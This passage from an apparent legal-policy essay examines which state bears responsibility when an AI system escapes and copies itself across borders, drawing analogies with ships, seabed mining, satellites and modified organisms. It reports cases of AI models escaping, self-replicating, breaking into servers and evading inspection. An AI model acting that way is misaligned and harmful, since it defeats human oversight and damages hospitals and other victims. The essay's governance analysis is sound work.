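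A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. If the home state's poor supervision let an AI system escape, that state may be the least able to justify acting against the system alone, even though it knows the model best.

The Security Council could authorise action without these difficulties. In 2008 it allowed foreign navies to pursue pirates in Somali waters, with the consent of Somalia's government, which could not police those waters itself. A similar resolution could help with copies in a state that cannot act against them itself. It would be very unlikely to pass if the copies were in Russia or China, since each can veto it.

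### Does disabling a copy remotely breach sovereignty?

Since 1 October 2026, Japan's police and armed forces have had the power to break into an attacking server and neutralise it before any damage occurs, according to TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026). The law covers foreign servers, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* notes, and The Record reports that it applies below the level of an armed attack. Officials must consult the foreign minister before acting on a server abroad.

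The power could be well suited to an AI system that is about to copy itself, because there may be more copies by the time any damage occurs. But Japan's government will not gain its related powers to collect and use communications data until 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then, it may struggle to find the right servers in time.

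Such an operation may be unlawful abroad even if domestic law authorises it. Under the African Union's common position, a state acts unlawfully whenever it accesses systems on another state's territory without authorisation, however slight the effects. The United Kingdom takes nearly the opposite view. Its attorney general said in 2018 that he could not find a specific rule of sovereignty online beyond the ban on intervention in another state's affairs. The Pentagon's general counsel said in 2020 that there was too little state practice to show a general ban on cyber operations abroad without consent.

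Many other governments take positions between these and look at how serious the effects are. Deleting one program from a hijacked machine may cause little damage, and the owner may welcome it. The *Tallinn Manual* gives damage less weight in such cases. It treats taking over a botnet's servers abroad to gather evidence for a prosecution as a breach of sovereignty unless the territorial state consents, because police work there is reserved for that state.

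That is the more convincing approach to clean-up operations. If good intentions and slight damage were enough, any government could enter foreign computers whenever it said it was removing dangerous software, and the owner's government could not check what else it did there. UNIDIR (2023) also warns that operations against foreign infrastructure may lead to escalation.

Mistakes about the source of an attack make this risk worse. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company first suspected a deliberate attack by another AI laboratory, presumably a Chinese one, according to Open Forum's *Running amok*. A government that made the same mistake might break into servers in a country that had nothing to do with the attack.

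### Could the home state's duty require remote action?

The duty of prevention cannot require the home state to act unlawfully, so it does not normally require that state to disable copies abroad without the host state's consent. Necessity may excuse a government that decides to do so anyway, but it does not create a duty to act.

On the British view of sovereignty, deleting the copies remotely might break no rule. The home state could not then cite the law as its reason for doing nothing, and an affected state could ask why it had not deleted them. Governments that want the freedom to act in foreign networks may not welcome that consequence. The home state could still reply that the operation was too risky or might damage equipment people depend on.

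Under any reading of the law, a host state's consent removes the legal obstacle to the home state acting there. Suppose a poor country finds copies of the system in its hospitals and invites the home state to remove them. If the home state has a safe, tested tool and refuses to use or share it, it would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. The same reasoning could apply to a server on a ship with no nationality, because there is no flag state whose consent the home state would need.

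Reasonable care has an upper limit even where the law leaves a state free to act. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme measures against an AI system that has spread out of control, such as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or trying to shut down the global internet. Either could do more harm to other states than most copies would, and Barnett thinks even these measures might fail.

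## How do treaties on other cross-border risks choose the responsible state?

Governments have used treaties to settle in advance which state is responsible for ships, deep-sea mines, satellites and genetically modified organisms that may harm other countries. Companies have found ways around several of these rules. No such rule exists for AI, and if one were adopted, AI developers would have many of the same opportunities to avoid it.

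### Ships and the flag state

On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to the state whose flag it flies. That state registers the ship, surveys it and sets rules for the crew. The responsible state is clear because a ship may have only one flag, but the owner can choose the flag.

*Towards 'Flags of Convenience' in Space?* (Von der Dunk, 2012) describes how many shipping companies went "license shopping", registering their ships in countries with low fees and weak safety or employment rules. Some countries with little maritime industry ended up with enormous fleets. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage.

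Governments first tried to strengthen the link between ship and state. A 1958 treaty required a "genuine link", and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea added detailed duties, such as regular surveys and qualified officers. Neither treaty defined the link. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided that other states could not refuse to recognise a ship's nationality just because its link to the flag state was weak. Von der Dunk concluded that the problem persisted, but added that nobody can measure how many accidents the stricter duties prevented.

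In March 2013 a West African fisheries commission asked ITLOS about foreign ships fishing illegally in its members' waters, according to ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Its Advisory Opinion Regarding Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Fishing Activities* (2015). ITLOS (2015) held that the coastal state has primary responsibility for the fish in its waters, but that the flag state must also take the necessary measures to keep its ships from fishing there illegally. If the coastal state reports a ship, the flag state must investigate, act if appropriate, and tell the coastal state what it did. The flag state's penalties must be heavy enough to deter offenders and take away their profits.

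This division of responsibility would be a good model for the home state of a developer or cloud company. The state where the server is located would have the main responsibility, but the home state would still have to answer a complaint, whereas the UN's cyber norms only encourage states to do so. However, the tribunal was interpreting a treaty about the sea, and its opinion is not binding.

Port inspection, by contrast, doesn't depend on the flag state. An owner can still register a ship in a country with lax enforcement, but the ship has to enter a port to unload. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany. Four years later, European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships in port. Inspectors can hold an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it, and can ban one that keeps failing. Since 2016 a separate UN treaty has required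 its members to deny port services to foreign ships that have fished illegally.

A large data centre or a large market is the closest AI equivalent of a port. A host state could refuse to let a developer rent computing power unless the developer's home state supervises it properly. This would put pressure on companies that want chips and customers, but it would do little about an escaped copy, which runs without anyone's permission. Such a copy resembles the tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil under the flags of countries that never registered them and avoid ports where inspectors might board.

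### Seabed mining and the sponsoring state

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the deep seabed beyond national waters must be sponsored by its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too.

ITLOS's seabed chamber explained in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) that these links are not enough by themselves. No state has to sponsor a company, so a state that does so chooses to take on the duty. A developer's home state acquires its duties without such a choice, simply because the company is there.

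The question arose because Nauru, which has about 10,000 people, wanted to sponsor a mining company and feared that it could not afford the liability. The chamber held that a sponsor pays only if it failed in its own duties and damage resulted, so a state that adopts suitable laws and enforces them is not liable when its contractor breaks the rules. This can leave damage that nobody has to pay for, and the chamber suggested a trust fund to cover it.

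The chamber refused, however, to let poor sponsoring states meet a generally lower standard. Otherwise companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries in poor ones to escape stricter controls, and sponsoring states "of convenience" would spread. Its main exception was the duty to take precautions under scientific uncertainty, which may be stricter for states with greater capabilities.

Ownership has still caused problems for the rule. Nauru's contractor became a subsidiary of a Canadian company, now called The Metals Company, but the International Seabed Authority has not required Canada to sponsor the contractor as well. In practice, the authority has looked much more at which state regulates the contractor than at who owns it. In April 2025, The Metals Company applied through an American subsidiary for permission to mine under a 1980 American law. The United States has never joined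 the 1982 convention, so the company was trying to mine outside the treaty's system.

The double link is the most useful part of this regime for AI. Under it, Google DeepMind, a British company with an American parent, would need both Britain and the United States to accept responsibility for it. The United States would be included only if "control" covers ownership, which a treaty on AI would have to state expressly.

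The chamber's reasoning about equal standards would also fit a state that invites an AI developer in, since that state can refuse if it cannot supervise the company, but not a poor country that finds copies of an AI system on its hospital computers and had no chance to refuse them.

### Space and the state of registry

Space law ties an activity to a state in several ways at once. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states bear responsibility for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. The state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Kerrest, a French space lawyer, points out that a launching state is liable for compensation even when a private company carries out the activity.

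A state counts as a launching state if it launches a space object, pays for or arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Several states can therefore be liable for one satellite, and they remain liable even if the operator moves the satellite to another registry.

Plans to put data centres in orbit make these rules relevant to AI. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission approved an application by SpaceX to launch up to a million of them (Neenan (2026), *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). The commission attached conditions and deferred part of the application (EconoTimes (2026), *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan*). SpaceX must have the first in orbit by November 2033, half by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040. In May it disclosed plans to start deploying them as early as 2028, well before the first deadline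 (Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026), *In orbit*).

Suppose an AI system on one of these satellites attacks a hospital in Peru. If an American company operates the satellite, and it was launched from Florida and is on the American registry, the United States is the operator's home state, a launching state and the state of registry. No other country has a stronger claim based on territory, as Finland would if the server stood there. An orbital data centre may therefore be the easiest case in which to name the responsible state. It is less clear whether the United States could meet the duty, because American licensing covers launches, radio frequencies and remote sensing but has no specific rules for AI data centres, as the industry blog Project DISCO notes.

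The registry is less complete than the treaty suggests. *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), a study by the UN's space office, UNOOSA, reports that states had registered 15,550 of the almost 17,000 satellites launched by then, leaving out about one in twelve. It also found that governments use different criteria to decide which of them is the state of registry. For example, an Indian rocket launched the French company's satellite Spot-7 in 2014, and the satellite soon passed to Azerbaijan, but none of the three countries registered it at the time.

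Lawyers have worried for years that space operators would choose registries as shipowners choose flags. Taghdiri (2015), in *Flags of Convenience and the Commercial Space Flight Industry*, argued that existing law could not deal with this. Von der Dunk found that the treaty on registering space objects contains little that resembles a genuine link. The liability of launching states partly remedies this by giving them a financial reason to supervise operators. But von der Dunk also found that governments differ in how much of the compensation they recover from the company. The United States capped the amount at $500 million or less, and a company could look for a country with a lower cap.

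The liability rules have a more basic weakness when applied to AI. Lupi and de Sá e Frade explain that a launching state is strictly liable for damage on Earth, so nobody has to prove fault, but that the treaties were written for physical damage, not data breaches or interrupted services. Under the liability treaty, Peru can claim compensation if a satellite falls on the Peruvian hospital, but probably not if an AI system on the same satellite encrypts the hospital's records.

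Identifying the responsible state is also harder when a system uses satellites from more than one country. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, imagines a Gulf-backed company that sends data through both American and Chinese satellites under a confidential contract. A copy of an AI system could move between the two countries' satellites in the same way, and the responsible state would change with each move.

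Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* proposes extending the registry state's jurisdiction over a satellite to the data and software on board. The proposal is mainly about privacy and export controls, but it would also prevent a registry state from arguing that it controls the hardware but has no authority over the AI system running on it. The rule would stop being useful once a copy of the system reached a computer on the ground.

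The European Union is considering a rule closer to port inspection. Under Article 27 of its draft Space Act, which may still change, certain companies could supply space-based data in the EU only if the satellites that generated the data are on the EU's registry. Operators could register elsewhere, but they would lose customers.

### Modified organisms and the state of release

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000, is the closest match to the problem of an AI system's copies spreading across borders. Modified plants and microbes reproduce, and wind or water can carry their offspring over a border without anyone intending it. Responsibility under the Protocol therefore depends on where the organism escaped, whatever the nationality of the company that designed it.

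Under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, each party must take measures to prevent living modified organisms from crossing borders unintentionally, such as requiring a risk assessment before an organism's first release. If a party learns of a release under its jurisdiction that may spread abroad and significantly harm biodiversity there, it must notify the countries likely to be affected and immediately consult them so that they can decide on their own emergency measures.

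The notice should describe the organism and its estimated quantity, when and how it escaped, what harm it might do, and how to manage the risk. It must also name a contact. With small changes, a government could use the same form for an escaped AI model. Recipients would want to know which model it is, how many copies there may be, what it can do, and how to recognise it.

This division of work suits what happens after an AI system escapes, when the home state has useful knowledge but cannot lawfully remove copies in other countries. It would also cover a laboratory that loses its model's weights while working outside its home country. But the duty to notify begins only when the government knows of the release, so a treaty on AI would also need to make companies report escapes.

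One serious difficulty with the Protocol is that the United States, Canada and Argentina, which all grow large amounts of modified crops, never joined. In 2001 researchers reported modified genes in native maize in the Mexican state of Oaxaca, although Mexico had stopped approving the planting of modified maize in 1998. Experts later thought the genes probably came from grain imported from the United States and planted by small farmers. The Protocol was not yet in force, but it would not have bound the United States anyway. A treaty on AI without the United States or China would have the same gap, and the gap would matter more.

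The other difficulty arises when nobody can trace an organism in time. In 2017 Finnish regulators found that orange petunias on sale were genetically modified. Breeders had been selling similar plants in several countries for years, apparently without knowing they were modified. The colour seems to go back to a German experiment in the 1980s, but by 2017 there was no recent release to report and no obvious state to report it. Each country had to withdraw the plants from its shops.

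A supplementary agreement, in force since 2018, deals with the damage. The authorities in the country concerned must identify the responsible operator, who may be the developer, the importer or someone else in control of the organism, and require them to respond. If the operator does not, the authorities may do the work themselves and try to recover the cost. If they cannot find an operator, the government bears the cost.

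Organisms are an imperfect comparison for autonomous AI systems because they do not look for new hosts or hide from inspectors. They also reproduce more slowly. Maize takes a season, so a week spent consulting neighbouring governments would be a short delay, but with software it would be far too long.

### What do existing AI agreements and proposals say?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding treaty on AI in general. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. Parties to the convention promise to keep activities throughout an AI system's life consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

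The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must address the risks but may choose how. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover tests of an unfinished agent with live internet access.

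The convention gives each party duties over the activities it must regulate, but it does not put either the home state or the host state first. If a British laboratory's agent ran on a server in Norway and attacked someone in Japan, all three governments could be parties and still disagree about who should act first. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke counts the convention among instruments that suffer from limited scope, exclusivity or a lack of enforcement.

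*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), published in July by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, recommends a binding treaty limited to extreme AI risks. It would cover loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Everything else would stay voluntary or national. In return for joining, countries without an AI industry would get help with access to the technology, because Stauffacher thinks most of them would otherwise refuse.

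The treaty would apply to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and show abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. This keeps it narrow enough to negotiate, but it would not cover the 27-billion-parameter model in Palisade's chain. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Even with 100 trillion tokens, that model would need about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about a sixth of the lower limit. Stauffacher accepts that fixed compute thresholds are becoming a weaker guide to ability and wants a UN scientific panel to review them.

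Stauffacher's recommendations specify which systems the treaty would cover, but not which state would be responsible for each one. His model is banking, where governments agreed after the 2008 crisis on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. Banking also has a rule for assigning responsibility, which followed the 1991 collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International. That bank had its holding company in Luxembourg and its main offices in London, and no single regulator oversaw all of it. In 1992, the main banking regulators agreed that each international bank must have one home authority that supervises the whole bank. A host country may restrict or exclude a bank if its home authority cannot do this adequately.

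Tran also compares AI with other dangerous activities, including nuclear power, where treaties channel liability to the plant's operator, which makes it easy for victims to know whom to sue. But Tran deliberately does not propose an institution for AI, and a rule about which company pays would not by itself settle which government must stop the harm.

### One named state or an ordered list?

A treaty on AI could make a single state responsible for each system, much as each ship has one flag state. Other governments would know which state to warn, and that state could not claim that another was responsible. But preventing harm would then depend entirely on that one state being known, willing and able to act.

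The alternative is an ordered list, in which the next state takes the lead if the first cannot be identified or does not respond. No treaty contains such a list for AI, but drafters could build one from the older regimes. The developer's current home state would come first, because it can give the developer orders. Next would be the state that controls the parent company, and then the state where the developer trained the model. If investigators could identify none of these, the state that first found a copy of the system would lead until they identified one.

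Suppose a developer trains a model in state A, moves to state B, and then loses the weights. In a separate case, officials in state C find a copy of a model whose files have been altered so that nobody can tell where it came from.

| Rule | The developer that moved | The copy of unknown origin |
|---|---|---|
| Current registration, as with ships | B alone, even if the developer chose it for its weak supervision | No state |
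| Place of training, which never changes | A alone, though it may no longer have power over the company | No state |
| Nationality and control, as in seabed mining | B, together with the parent company's state | No state |
| Place of release, as with modified organisms | The state where the weights escaped, which could be A, B or another | No state until someone traces the escape |
| Ordered list | B first, then the parent company's state, then A | C, until investigators find the origin |

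The list has two advantages. A would keep some responsibility after the company moved to B, so it would have a reason to set conditions before the company left. Some government would also always be responsible for an untraced copy, whereas under every single-state rule, altering the files might be enough to leave no state responsible.

An ordered list can also be unfair. The European Union long used one to decide which member state must examine an asylum claim. Family ties and visas came before the place of irregular entry, and the country of the first application came last. The rule on irregular entry put heavy pressure on Greece and Italy, which had done nothing to cause people to flee. State C could likewise end up leading an international response only because its officials were the first to look, and that prospect might tempt it not to look. Letting C hand the lead to a better-equipped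 state that agrees to take it, and sharing the cost, would reduce that temptation.

Handing responsibility from one state to the next also takes time. If each state on the list had one day to respond, an unbroken chain of copies spreading at the speed Palisade measured could reach at least 24 more machines before the second state took over. States should therefore use the list only to choose who coordinates the response. Each state should disconnect machines on its own territory without waiting its turn, just as the coastal state and the flag state both have duties over the same fishing boat.
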